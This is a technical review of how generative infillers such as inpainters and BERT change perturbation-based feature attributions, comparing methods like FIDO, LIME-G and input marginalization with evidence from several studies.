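# How generative infillers distort feature attributions

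## How a second model enters an explanation

Feature attribution explains a single decision of a machine-learning model. It gives each part of the input, such as a patch of a photograph or a word in a sentence, a number for its contribution to the model's output. Each number is an attribution, and together they form an attribution map, usually shown as a heatmap laid over the input. The model whose decision the map describes is called the explained model. It is usually a classifier, which returns a score for each class, for example 0.90 for "goose".

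Many attribution methods remove one part of the input, run the classifier again, and record how far the score moves. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) groups 26 such methods and characterises each by how it removes a part, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it condenses the measurements into an explanation. Some methods use a generative model for the removal step, so the explanation depends on that model as well as on the classifier. Someone who sees only the attribution map cannot tell which of the two a bright patch reflects.

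### Removing part of an input

Write f(x) for the score that the classifier gives the input x on the class of interest. A mask marks the region r to remove. The method puts a replacement into r, leaves the rest of x alone, and scores the altered input. The attribution of r is

$$a(r) = f(x) - f(\text{altered } x)$$

If covering a goose's head lowers the "goose" score from 0.90 to 0.30, the head gets an attribution of 0.60. A region whose removal changes nothing gets zero, and a region whose removal raises the score gets a negative number. Mapping a whole photograph takes many such measurements. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) describes a common procedure that slides a grey patch of 29 by 29 pixels across the image, three pixels at a time. This gives a grid of 66 by 66 attributions, which the program stretches to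 the size of the image. The equivalent in text is leave-one-out, which deletes a word or replaces it with a blank token and records the change in the score.

Most classifiers need a complete input, so removing part of an image means replacing it with something else, and the replacement carries information of its own. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, give the example of a green patch, which may count as evidence of grass and so raise the score of animals that often appear on grass, such as giraffes. Blurring instead leaves some of the original evidence behind, especially in scenes made of large smooth shapes such as mountains, which are still recognizable when blurred.

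A classifier learns from ordinary photographs or sentences, and few of those contain a grey square or lack a verb. In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that the classifier's score on such an input is extrapolation. The score may fall because the classifier has lost evidence it was using, or only because the input has become unusual, and subtracting one score from the other does not show which. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's illustrations, greying out the background lowered the "freight car" score from 0.832 to 0.003, although the car was still in the picture.

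The problem gets worse when a program searches for the mask instead of sliding a patch. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, looked for masks that lower the score as much as possible, and found that a naive search tends to exploit oddities of the network. One mask that was supposed to delete a pole instead drew sharp, unnatural marks in the sky, and the score still fell. Fong and Vedaldi made the masks smoother and shifted them at random to prevent such artifacts. They wanted plausible removals but had no model of how images are generated, so they replaced the removed content with a constant colour, noise or blur.

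A generative model can replace part of an input with plausible content. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) reframed the question as which region would most change the classifier's output if plausible alternatives replaced it. The model that produces those alternatives is the infiller. For images it is usually an inpainter, a network that fills in missing areas of pictures. For text it can be a masked language model such as BERT, which predicts a hidden word from the words around it. These fills look far more natural than grey squares, but they require what Sarpong and Commey call "an additional model whose own validity must be verified".

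### The general formula

An infiller G takes the kept part of the input, written x with the subscript \\r, and returns possible contents z for the gap. Usually more than one content is plausible, so the full calculation averages the classifier's score over all of them, each weighted by the probability the infiller gives it:

$$a_G(r) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim G(\cdot \mid x_{\setminus r})}\left[\, f(x_{\setminus r}, z) \,\right]$$

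Suppose a classifier scores a photograph of a desk at 0.90 for "office", and the mask hides an object on the desk. The infiller draws a keyboard three times in four, which gives a score of 0.80, and a plate of food one time in four, which gives 0.20. The average score is 0.65, so the hidden object gets an attribution of 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25.

With a single random fill, the same object gets either 0.10 or 0.70, depending on the draw. Averaging over repeated draws would bring the figure back to 0.25. Repetition does not help if the infiller always returns its one best guess, because the object then gets 0.10 every time, which leaves out the plate of food. Agarwal and Nguyen use one inpainter output for each mask. Averaging is easier in text, where the candidates form a list. This word-by-word averaging, called input marginalization, still takes time because there are many candidates: BERT's vocabulary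 has 30,522 tokens. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) kept only the ten most likely words for each gap, which on average held between 81% and 92% of the probability in its three datasets.

Some of these methods measure the change in log-odds, the logarithm of f/(1 − f), rather than in the score f itself. Log-odds magnify differences between scores near 0 or 1, which affects how large an attribution can get.

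### Deletion and preservation

Scoring one region at a time misses cases where two regions matter jointly, for example where either eye of a face is enough for the classifier. Several methods therefore search over whole masks. Fong and Vedaldi set out two versions of the search. Let m be a mask with the value 1 where the method keeps a pixel and 0 where it replaces it, and let Φ(x; m) be the altered image. The deletion objective is to find the smallest region whose replacement lowers the class score:

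$$\min_m \; \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f(\Phi(x; m))$$

The preservation objective is to find the smallest region that keeps the class score when everything else is replaced:

$$\min_m \; \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - f(\Phi(x; m))$$

The first term in each line is the size of the region, and λ sets how heavily size counts against the score.

The two searches can give very different answers for the same picture. Dabkowski and Gal show a photograph of seals in which the smallest sufficient region is little more than part of one seal's face, and the classifier is still over 90% confident when given only that region. The region that must be removed to stop the classifier recognising seals is much larger, because any seal left in view is enough.

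The choice between a deletion and a preservation objective matters more when an infiller is used. Under deletion, the infiller receives most of the scene and fills a fairly small gap, often where the main object was. Under preservation, it may receive only a beak and a patch of feathers and have to generate the rest of the image. If it completes the bird from the beak, the search can stop there, and the map then marks a region that was enough for the infiller and classifier together but may not be enough for the classifier alone.

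### Infiller error and infiller dependence

People who worry about infillers may have either of two things in mind, and much of the dispute comes from running them together.

Infiller error is the gap between the attribution computed with the actual infiller and the attribution that the true conditional distribution would give. The true conditional distribution, p, is how the removed part is really distributed in the data, given the part that was kept. Since f(x) appears in both attributions, it cancels:

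$$a_G(r) - a_p(r) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}[f(x_{\setminus r}, z)] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim G}[f(x_{\setminus r}, z)]$$

In the desk example, suppose keyboards and plates of food are equally common on such desks. The correct average is then 0.50 and the correct attribution 0.40, so the infiller error is −0.15. The formula measures the infiller's mistakes only through their effect on the classifier's output. A badly drawn plant causes no error if plants don't affect that output, while a faint change in texture can cause a large error. How natural a fill looks to a person is therefore only a rough guide to this error.

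Infiller dependence is broader. It covers any effect of the infiller's predictions on an attribution, including the effect that a perfect infiller would have. Suppose the infiller gives the original content of the gap a probability of q. With that probability the fill restores the input exactly and the score does not move, so the attribution reduces to

$$a_G(r) = (1 - q)\,\left(f(x) - \bar{f}_{\text{other}}\right)$$

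where the last term is the average score over the other fills. In a film review with the phrase "a good stepping stone", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.9793. The attribution of that word cannot then exceed about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, even if the classifier's verdict hangs entirely on it. Better training of the language model would not help much, because English speakers are also nearly certain of the word.

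That ceiling applies to scores in probabilities. In log-odds, which Pham and colleagues use, the ceiling is looser when the classifier is almost certain. If f(x) is 0.999, q is 0.98 and every other fill scores zero, the probability falls by only 0.02, but the log-odds to base 2 fall from about 10 to about 5.5. The factor of 1 − q still reduces the score, but a score near zero is then typical, not guaranteed.

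An infiller can change attributions even when it makes no errors. Suppose two thermometers in the same room always agree, and a model uses only the first. If the first reading is removed, a perfect infiller recovers it from the second, so the first thermometer gets an attribution of zero. The second also gets zero, because the model doesn't use it. If the replacement came instead from readings taken on random days, without regard to the second thermometer, the first would get all the credit. These are the conditional and marginal versions of removal, which Sarpong and Commey call two different definitions of an absent feature. They note that the two agree only when the features are independent.

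The zero is a mistake if the map should show which input the model reads, but it is correct if the map should show what information the model would lose, because the second thermometer supplies the same number. Improving the infiller doesn't settle which of the two the map should show.

### How an infiller can shape the map

Restoration happens when the infiller puts back the removed content, or content typical of the same class. When the front wheel of a bicycle is covered, the infiller draws another wheel. The "bicycle" score stays high, so the wheel gets almost no credit, even if the classifier relies heavily on wheels.

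The reverse problem occurs when the infiller hallucinates objects or features that the rest of the input does not support. For example, if someone masks a fruit bowl on a kitchen table and the infiller puts a cat in its place, the "kitchen" score may drop. The map then shows the fruit bowl as important, although the cat caused the drop.

An infiller can bring dataset bias into an explanation from its training images or text. An infiller trained on holiday snapshots may put palm trees on any beach, including a cold one in the north. If it replaces a masked stretch of dune with a palm tree and the "beach" score rises, the dune gets a negative attribution because it is less typical of a beach than the palm tree.

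Visual artefacts are flaws in how the fill looks, such as seams, smears or repeated texture. If an infiller replaces a patch of lawn with a smear, a classifier that separates photographs from paintings might respond to the smear as it would to brushwork. The original lawn would then seem to have been the evidence for "photograph".

Restoration can happen without any infiller error, since bicycles do have front wheels. Hallucinated content and artefacts are faults of the infiller, and a better one would produce fewer of them. Whether dataset bias counts as an error depends on the data used for comparison. The palm trees are wrong for beaches in general but may be right for the holiday snapshots.

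### Three positions

Chang and colleagues and Agarwal and Nguyen argue that infillers make explanations more faithful because the classifier is run on inputs close to its training data, and both groups report experiments in support. Pham and colleagues argue that averaging over a language model's suggestions hides what the classifier relies on, since even a perfect language model would leave predictable words with almost no credit. They found no evidence that this averaging works better than deleting the word. Covert and colleagues argue that averaging over the true conditional distribution is the only way to remove a feature consistently with the axioms of probability. On this view, dependence on the data is part of what an attribution is meant to measure, and the problem to reduce is infiller error.

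## The case that generative infilling makes explanations more faithful

Chang and colleagues regard any explanation that relies on unnatural inputs as unsatisfactory, because a classifier's score on such an input is extrapolation. Agarwal and Nguyen add a causal argument. The ideal way to measure an object's contribution would be to remove it from the scene, revealing what was behind it and leaving everything else unchanged. That is rarely possible with an existing photograph, so they use an inpainter to imitate it.

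Both groups worked between 2018 and 2020, and better inpainters have since replaced the ones they used. Their scores are now outdated, but papers from 2025 and 2026 make the same argument with newer generators.

### How FIDO learns a mask

Chang and colleagues call their method FIDO, because it fills in the "dropout region", the pixels that a random mask drops. It gives every pixel u a number θ_u between 0 and 1, the probability of keeping that pixel. With the preservation objective, the program looks for the values of θ that minimise

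$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \text{Bern}(\theta)}\left[\, \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - s(\Phi(x; m)) \,\right]$$

Here m is a mask made by one weighted coin flip per pixel, s is the log-odds of the class, and Φ(x; m) is the image after the infiller has replaced the dropped pixels. The search runs as follows:

1. Every θ_u starts at 0.5.
2. The program draws a small batch of masks from the current θ.
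3. For each mask, the infiller receives the kept pixels and fills in the rest.
4. The classifier scores the completed pictures, and the program computes L.
5. The program adjusts θ to lower L, then returns to step 2 with new masks.

After about 300 batches, which take roughly a minute per image on one graphics processor, θ is the attribution map. A value near 1 means the search had to keep that pixel.

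A coin flip has no gradient, so step 5 replaces it with a smooth approximation. The resulting gradients are noisy, and batches of fewer than four masks gave poor maps. To suppress stray specks, the program learns θ on a 56 by 56 grid, enlarges it to the full image, and penalises abrupt changes between neighbours.

Each mask either keeps a pixel or drops it entirely. Fong and Vedaldi's masks can instead blend a pixel with its replacement, so an infiller has no clear boundary between the pixels it is given and those it must fill. Chang and colleagues tried using a cutoff to make blended masks all-or-nothing, but the resulting maps depended heavily on the cutoff and were either too spread out or too sparse.

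They also compared the deletion and preservation objectives and found more artefacts under deletion. A search can lower one class's score by changing meaningless detail, because any change that favours one of the other 999 ImageNet classes will do it. Raising a particular class's score by accident is harder, so they used preservation for their remaining experiments.

Their strongest infiller was a network called Contextual Attention, which Agarwal and Nguyen call DeepFill-v1. On 50,000 ImageNet images they used the saliency metric of Dabkowski and Gal, which crops the picture to the smallest box around the important pixels, enlarges the crop and classifies it:

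$$\log(\max(a, 0.05)) - \log p$$

In this formula, a is the crop's share of the image area and p is the probability of the class. A small crop that the classifier still recognises gets a low score, so lower is better. FIDO scored −0.021 with the inpainter, against 0.766 with blur and 0.836 with the average colour. The boxes that people had drawn around the objects scored 0.392, which is worse than FIDO with the inpainter.

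The same maps did badly at locating objects. A box derived from the map missed the object in 57.0% of images with the inpainter and 51.6% with blur, while a fixed box in the centre missed in 46.9%. Chang and colleagues reply that people draw boxes around whole objects, whereas FIDO picks out small features and useful context. In a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, the map marked parts of the net around it. That defence is reasonable if the classifier does use the net, but the map alone can't show that it does.

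### An inpainter inside three existing methods

Agarwal and Nguyen added DeepFill-v1 to existing methods to compare each method with and without it. They used 2,000 correctly classified images from ImageNet, which mostly shows single objects, and 2,000 from Places365, which shows scenes. For each dataset, they used a ResNet-50 classifier and a DeepFill model that were both trained on that dataset. They also tried DeepFill-v2, and the overall results barely changed.

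For the sliding patch, the change is simple. At each position the inpainter fills the square that would otherwise be grey.

LIME divides an image into superpixels, which are irregular patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It removes random sets of them, scores each altered image, and fits a linear model that predicts the score from which superpixels are present. Each superpixel's weight in that model is its attribution. Agarwal and Nguyen used 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered images for each explanation. Their variant, LIME-G, fills the removed superpixels with DeepFill's output instead of grey.

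The third method, Meaningful Perturbation, is Fong and Vedaldi's search under the deletion objective. In preliminary tests, adding an inpainter to this search did not make its maps more accurate, so Agarwal and Nguyen rewrote the search. Their version, MP2, has no penalties for size or roughness and no random shifts. It starts with nothing removed, adds the two mask pixels with the largest gradients at each step, and stops when the class probability reaches chance (0.001 for ImageNet). MP2 replaces the chosen region with blur, and MP2-G replaces it with an inpainted fill. The inpainter should therefore be judged by comparing MP2-G with MP2, because MP2-G also differs from the original method in its search.

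### What different fills do to the classifier's output

If a fill removes an object properly, the classifier should no longer recognise the object. Agarwal and Nguyen used a segmentation model to cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole in four ways and tested the images on a separate classifier, Inception-v3. It gave the right class for 92.3% of the originals, 26.4% of the blurred versions, 13.3% of the greyed ones and 8.9% of the inpainted ones. They describe both blurred and greyed objects in their summary as three times more recognisable than inpainted ones, but the ratio for grey is about 1.5.

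Random noise did even better, at 4.4%, although a noise-filled hole leaves the bird's outline visible and looks nothing like a photograph. A low recognition rate is therefore not enough to show that a fill is good, because the noise may just have disrupted the classifier.

The test provides clearer evidence against blur. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred all 2,000 images from edge to edge, the average probability of the correct class was still 0.3198.

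A second set of tests removed pixels whose loss should not change the classifier's output. Chang and colleagues removed random pixels from 1,000 images, reasoning that scattered gaps should not hide the object. The correct class kept a higher probability with generative fills than with average colour, blur or noise. Agarwal and Nguyen moved a patch of 53 by 53 pixels around 1,000 ImageNet images. When the patch was outside the box around the object, the average change in probability was 0.09 with grey and 0.04 with infill. They take this to mean that grey patches spread attribution over empty surroundings and blur the outline of the object in the map. However, some of the difference may arise because the infiller restored surroundings that the classifier uses.

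Grey fills can also make the classifier recognise a different object. Agarwal and Nguyen collected 100,000 of LIME's grey samples, 500 from each of 200 images. The classifier put about 20.5% of them in three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-woods, a mushroom. An even spread over 1,000 classes would put 0.3% there. The labels of the inpainted samples were spread almost evenly. According to their appendix, Agarwal and Nguyen chose 100 images on which LIME-G had given more stable maps than LIME and 100 on which it had given less stable ones. The exact percentage may therefore not hold for ImageNet as a whole, but the selection is unlikely to explain a bias this large.

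For one photograph of a kuvasz, a large white dog, filling missing superpixels with grey made LIME's map unreliable. The classifier labelled four of five grey samples "paper towel" and gave the dog a probability near zero whichever superpixels were missing. LIME's linear model had almost no variation to fit, and its map changed with the random seed. With inpainted samples, the probability stayed high until the dog's eye was removed, and the maps consistently highlighted the eye.

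### Accuracy scores

Agarwal and Nguyen relied on indirect measures because no standard dataset had known correct attributions. Localization error is the share of images in which a box derived from the attribution map overlaps too little with the box people drew. The deletion score is the area under the curve of class probability as pixels are blanked, starting with the most highly attributed. Lower is better for every score in the table.

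| Method | Fill | Localization error, ImageNet | Deletion, ImageNet | Deletion, Places365 | Saliency metric, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | grey | 41.9% | 0.1996 | 0.2560 | 0.3774 |
| Sliding patch | DeepFill | 38.95% | 0.1769 | 0.1944 | 0.3122 |
| LIME | grey | 28.05% | 0.1355 | 0.1919 | 0.1191 |
| LIME | DeepFill | 26.55% | 0.1171 | 0.1582 | 0.1159 |
| Original Meaningful Perturbation | blur | 29.35% | 0.1654 | 0.2014 | 0.1182 |
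| MP2 | blur | 24.4% | 0.1530 | 0.1980 | 0.0890 |
| MP2 | DeepFill | 24.03% | 0.1311 | 0.1871 | 0.0540 |
| FIDO | DeepFill | 27.9% | 0.1638 | 0.1987 | 0.1071 |

The inpainted version beats its direct counterpart in every column, which is the best quantitative support for the 2020 case. The deletion test blanks pixels instead of infilling them, so it gave the inpainted versions no obvious advantage. These results don't establish that any of the scores measures faithfulness.

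The improvement varies widely. Agarwal and Nguyen's rewritten search cut the localization error of Meaningful Perturbation by almost five points, and the inpainter cut it by another 0.37 points, or about seven images in 2,000. The sliding patch improved by nearly three points but remained close to the error from drawing a box around the whole image, which they report as 39.7% in one place and 38.56% in another. For LIME, the saliency metric hardly changed. They also write that MP2-G outperformed all the other methods on deletion, but LIME-G has the lower, and therefore better, score on both datasets.

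### Stability of the maps

An explanation that changes with an arbitrary setting is hard to trust. Agarwal and Nguyen suspected that explanations vary partly because classifiers score unrealistic images erratically, so they expected infilling to reduce the variation. They compared maps of the same image across five patch sizes, five random batches of LIME samples, or three mask sizes. One of their measures was structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images.

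LIME gained the most. Its structural similarity between runs rose from 0.553 to 0.647 with 50 superpixels and from 0.163 to 0.371 with 150. The sliding patch's structural similarity rose from 0.698 to 0.781, but its rank correlation, which compares only the order of the attributions, fell from 0.404 to 0.317. MP2's structural similarity barely changed, while its rank correlation rose from 0.522 to 0.698.

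Plain LIME was more stable mostly on images of birds and medium-sized objects. LIME-G did better on scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, which Agarwal and Nguyen connect with what DeepFill can paint. In examples where LIME-G did worse, the class probability stayed high whatever the mask covered. The linear model then has too little variation to fit, as it does when grey samples have probabilities near zero.

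A later test reverses the LIME result. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) explained each of 100 images ten times and measured how well the rankings of the top ten superpixels agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Plain LIME scored 0.889 and LIME-G 0.723. Their own method, LILI, which uses the newer inpainter LaMa, scored 0.852. They suggest that filling with a flat colour gives more stable rankings because a missing superpixel always looks the same, while an inpainted one depends on what else is missing.

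The two experiments differ in several ways. Lindl and colleagues filled superpixels with their own average colour instead of a uniform grey, enlarged the masks of both inpainting methods by five pixels, and compared only rankings. It isn't clear which of these differences reversed the result, but the claim that infilling makes LIME more stable no longer holds in general. Stability is also weak evidence of faithfulness, since a method that returned the same map for every classifier would be perfectly stable.

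### Answers to imperfect infillers

Defenders of infilling accept that inpainters make mistakes, and one of their answers is to use many fills so that no single mistake determines the attribution map. FIDO draws new masks at every step, and LIME-G fills the same superpixel repeatedly with different neighbours missing. This helps with mistakes that vary from mask to mask, but not with content that the infiller adds almost every time.

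Another answer is to use masks the infiller can handle. Agarwal and Nguyen prefer deletion because DeepFill was trained to fill gaps in scenes that are otherwise intact. When it had to fill in the scene around a small intact region instead, it painted feathers and beaks into the backgrounds of bird photographs. Chang and colleagues chose preservation with the same inpainter because deletion gave them more artefacts. Both groups agree that infilling helps, and each has a plausible reason for its choice of search.

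The edge of the mask also affects what the infiller draws. Lindl and colleagues covered three rose hips with a superpixel that left thin traces of them at its border, and LaMa rebuilt the hips from the traces. Extending the mask by a few pixels hides them. In their tests on 100 images, an extension of three pixels gave the best average saliency metric (lower is better), −1.816 against −1.766 with no extension, but eight pixels gave −1.692, worse than no extension. Larger masks overlap the neighbouring superpixels, which makes it harder to tell which one caused a change.

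The third answer is that generators will improve. Chang and colleagues concede that the infiller limits how good their explanations can be, and expect that limit to rise as generative modelling progresses. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) develops the idea for medical images, where the replacement is a generated healthy version of a diseased scan. One of its propositions is that attributions improve continuously as the generated version approaches the true one. It is hard to check how close the two are, because nobody has a scan of the same patient without the disease. The paper uses the classifier's features to compare generated scans with real healthy ones as groups, which can't show whether a generated scan is right for a particular patient.

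Lindl and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that generators have improved. They used the Fréchet Inception distance, which measures how far a set of images lies from real photographs in the features of a neural network, so a lower score means a closer match. LaMa's fills scored 6.7, superpixels filled with their average colour scored 30.5, and DeepFill's fills scored 56.5. LaMa also gave better saliency scores than plain LIME, which supports the argument for modern inpainters. However, DeepFill scored worse than flat colour, which suggests that realism may not be the reason LIME-G scored well in the 2020 results. The DeepFill score comes from a reimplementation of LIME-G, and LIME's scattered holes are probably hard for an older inpainter to fill.

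A poor generator can also produce better faithfulness scores. *GRAIL* (2026), a method for explaining time-series models, directly checks whether real observations fall within the generator's predicted ranges as often as they should. They did not, and the mismatch was present in the groups of data where the attributions scored as most faithful. The paper therefore evaluates its generator with this kind of check rather than by the quality of the explanations.

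### The argument with diffusion models

Diffusion models build an image by removing noise in many small steps, and they can usually follow a written prompt. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used one to explain a detector that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They wanted edited images that an ecologist could assess as real scenes. They compared four inpainters by eye and chose Stable Diffusion. LaMa often gave unrealistic or incomplete fills on these images, despite its good results on ImageNet.

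Stable Diffusion was used to replace the seals in 44 images with ice or water, and the detector found nothing in 36 of them. The surroundings alone were not enough to produce a detection in those 36 images, but because the edits removed whole animals, they can't show which of the animals' features mattered. A reverse experiment placed the original seals on 15 new backgrounds each, and the detector missed the seals in only 42 of the 660 resulting images. Together, the results are good evidence that this detector depends more on the animal than on the scene. The study did not test grey or blurred removals, so it does not show that infilling with Stable Diffusion explains the detector more faithfully than those methods would.

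Other edits were harder to interpret. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues tried to replace seals with boats. The inpainter produced a plausible boat in 20 images, but the detector still reported a seal in ten of them. The researchers infer that the detector confuses the outlines and textures of boats and seals. However, the inpainter had to fit each boat into a seal-shaped gap, which may explain some of those detections. In another case, two edits looked much alike, but one produced no detection and the other produced a detection with a confidence of 0.45. The researchers list the model's priors, the random seed and the quality of the masks as limitations, and recommend the method for occasional checks because it is slow.

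*Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026) uses Stable Diffusion 2 instead of blur or flat colour to find which regions of an image matter for answering a question about it. For each region, a second model writes a prompt listing what should and should not appear there to make the correct answer false. This makes restoration less likely, but the fill is no longer a sample of what would plausibly be there. The method tests whether some new content in that region could change the answer, which differs from the average in the general formula. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, use diffusion fills to score other explanation methods, also to keep the inputs realistic.

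Changing the infiller is one way to test how much a result depends on it. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removes objects from scenes to see which ones matter most to the descriptions that people and vision-language models give. The study first made these edits with a diffusion model, Nano Banana 2, then repeated them with a different type of inpainter. The vision-language models still relied more than people did on an object's size and central position, and were less sensitive to whether it was a person. The overall pattern is therefore unlikely to come from the quirks of one inpainter, although the attribution of a single object in a single scene could still differ between the two inpainters.

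## The case that infilling hides what the classifier relies on

The main evidence against infilling comes from text, because a language model can often guess a missing word exactly. Pham and colleagues criticize input marginalization, which Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*. Much of the dispute is about whether a word should get less credit because it is easy to guess.

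### What Kim and colleagues wanted to fix

Kim and colleagues give the example of a film review that reads "It's also, clearly, great fun". Their classifier gave it a score of 0.979 for "positive". When they replaced the second comma with an empty padding token, the score fell to 0.890, so the comma seemed to matter. They attribute the drop to the unfamiliar input. BERT instead fills the same position with ordinary words. With "a" the score is 0.977. With "not" it is 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002, so the average score, weighted by those probabilities, barely changes and the comma receives almost no attribution.

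They then compared the attributions with tags that people had given individual words. Words tagged as neutral had an average attribution of 0.053 with input marginalization and 0.175 with padding. In positive reviews, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 72% of the words tagged as positive with input marginalization and 64% with padding.

Kim and colleagues also expect better language models to give better explanations. When they trained BERT further on film reviews, in one example the attribution of "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" fell from 0.631 to 0.321. They count this as an improvement because neither word should reveal much about whether a review is positive.

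However, these low attributions may come from the language model alone. It can easily guess "film" in a film review and commas almost anywhere, so input marginalization would give these tokens low attributions even if the classifier relied on them.

### Why predictable words get less credit

If the language model assigns the original word a probability of q, the word's attribution is 1 − q times the gap between f(x) and the average score with other words in its place, so it cannot exceed 1 − q. A decisive but predictable word can therefore receive a lower attribution than a word that affects the classifier much less.

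Suppose a classifier gives a review 0.95 for "positive", and one word is decisive, because the score averages 0.05 when other words replace it. Suppose also that BERT gives the decisive word a probability of 0.9793, as it does for "stepping" in "a good stepping stone". The attribution is then 0.0207 × 0.90, or about 0.019. A second word matters less, because the score still averages 0.65 when other words replace it, but BERT gives it a probability of only 0.10. Its attribution is 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27, about fourteen times that of the decisive word.

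*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) proposed a very similar method that measures changes in probability, so this ceiling applies to it directly. Input marginalization uses log-odds to base 2, which converts the original score of 0.95 to 4.25. Averaging over fills for the decisive word lowers the score to 0.931, or 3.76 in log-odds, so the word gets an attribution of 0.49, compared with about 3.2 for the weaker word.

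The result changes when the classifier is almost certain:

| | Decisive word | Weaker word |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the original word | 0.9793 | 0.10 |
| Average score with other words | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Attribution in probability, f(x) = 0.95 | 0.019 | 0.27 |
| Attribution in log-odds, f(x) = 0.95 | 0.49 | 3.2 |
| Attribution in log-odds, f(x) = 0.9999 | 7.7 | 12.2 |

Pham and colleagues write that input marginalization always gives highly predictable words an attribution near zero. That claim is too strong, because an attribution of 7.7 is far from zero on the scale the method uses.

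Both scales rank the words in the same order, though, because every word in a sentence starts from the same f(x) and is ranked by how far the average score falls. The decisive word therefore ranks below the weaker one even when the classifier is almost certain, and looking for the brightest words will still mislead a reader.

### How often BERT guesses the word

Pham and colleagues used three datasets. SST contains sentences of about 20 tokens from film reviews. In e-SNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. MultiRC contains questions about passages, and its inputs average 299 tokens.

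Pham and colleagues hid one word at a time and looked at BERT's first choice to replace it. This matched the original word 49% of the time on SST, 59% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC. When BERT was right, it gave the word an average probability between 0.81 and 0.86. They use the lower figure to set an "upper-bound" of 0.19 on the attribution of such words. But 0.81 is an average, so the attribution can exceed 0.19 for a word that BERT guesses less confidently. The bound also does not apply to attributions measured in log-odds.

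On SST and e-SNLI, words that people had marked as important were harder to guess than other words. BERT recovered 41% of the important words on SST and 43% on e-SNLI, but 69% on MultiRC. In short texts, the ceiling therefore affects important words somewhat less often than other words, though it still affects many of them.

The average size of the attributions only partly fits this account. It was smaller for input marginalization than for leave-one-out on MultiRC (0.02 versus 0.09) and SST (0.17 versus 0.22). On e-SNLI, both methods averaged 0.15, even though BERT had correctly guessed more than half of the words there.

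### Comparison with the words people marked

If restoration hides important words, input marginalization should miss words that people consider important. Pham and colleagues tested this by turning each attribution map into a set of highlighted words, using the cutoff that worked best for each method. Precision is the share of highlighted words that people also marked, recall is the share of human-marked words that the method highlighted, and F1 combines the two. The e-SNLI rows count only words that all three annotators marked.

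| Dataset | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Input marginalization | 0.513 | 0.525 | 0.519 |
| SST | Leave-one-out | 0.476 | 0.608 | 0.534 |
| e-SNLI | Input marginalization | 0.381 | 0.570 | 0.457 |
| e-SNLI | Leave-one-out | 0.469 | 0.588 | 0.521 |
| MultiRC | Input marginalization | 0.178 | 0.063 | 0.093 |
| MultiRC | Leave-one-out | 0.194 | 0.288 | 0.232 |

Leave-one-out had higher recall and F1 than input marginalization on every dataset, as the criticism predicts. Input marginalization had higher precision on SST, so the words it highlighted there were slightly more likely to be ones that people had marked.

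The gap is widest on MultiRC, where leave-one-out had about 4.6 times the recall of input marginalization and 2.5 times the F1. (Pham and colleagues report these ratios as two and four in their text, which does not match their table.) This comparison is also the least reliable. Annotators marked whole sentences in MultiRC, so a method that highlights only a few words will have low recall even if it chooses them well. Input marginalization highlighted 6% of the tokens, leave-one-out 27% and people 16%. The classifier was also right only 69% of the time, which makes it less likely that it relied on the same sentences as the annotators.

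Even on the other datasets, people marked the words that support the correct answer, but a classifier can reach that answer in other ways. Agreement with people is therefore only indirect evidence of what the classifier uses. Retraining tests showed no advantage for input marginalization either. When Pham and colleagues randomized part of the classifier, input marginalization's attributions changed less than leave-one-out's.

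Keeping only ten words per gap, as Pham and colleagues did, also changed the maps. Kim and colleagues averaged over every word with a probability above 1 in 100,000, an average of 791 words per gap, and got almost the same attributions as with the full vocabulary. The ten-word maps had an average correlation of 0.72 with the maps from this larger set. The two versions scored about the same on the deletion tests, but individual maps could differ noticeably.

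### Deleting one word and deleting many

The argument for infilling assumes that deletion disturbs the classifier. Pham and colleagues found that deleting one word lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on SST, 4.9 on e-SNLI and 1.1 on MultiRC. Using BERT to replace the word instead lowered it by 2.2, 4.9 and 0.2 points. They conclude that deleting a single word does too little damage to justify an infiller.

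Accuracy misses changes in the score that don't change the predicted label. In Kim and colleagues' example review, replacing the comma with a padding token lowered the score by 0.089 without changing the label, but that drop would still misleadingly highlight the comma.

One of Pham and colleagues' own examples shows a weakness of leave-one-out. The classifier gave "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age" a "positive" score of 1.0 whichever word they deleted, even "entertaining". So when attribution is measured as a change in probability, leave-one-out too gives every word in that review an attribution of about zero.

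LIME deletes about half the words at once, which lowered accuracy by 16 points on SST, 26 on e-SNLI and 18 on MultiRC. Pham and colleagues therefore tried filling the gaps with BERT's most likely words. The retraining tests slightly favoured the version with BERT, but agreement with people's highlights on SST did not improve (F1 was 0.568 for plain LIME and 0.557 with BERT). Training BERT further on film reviews did not raise its score. If the retraining tests are reliable, infilling can help when deletion would leave only fragments of the text.

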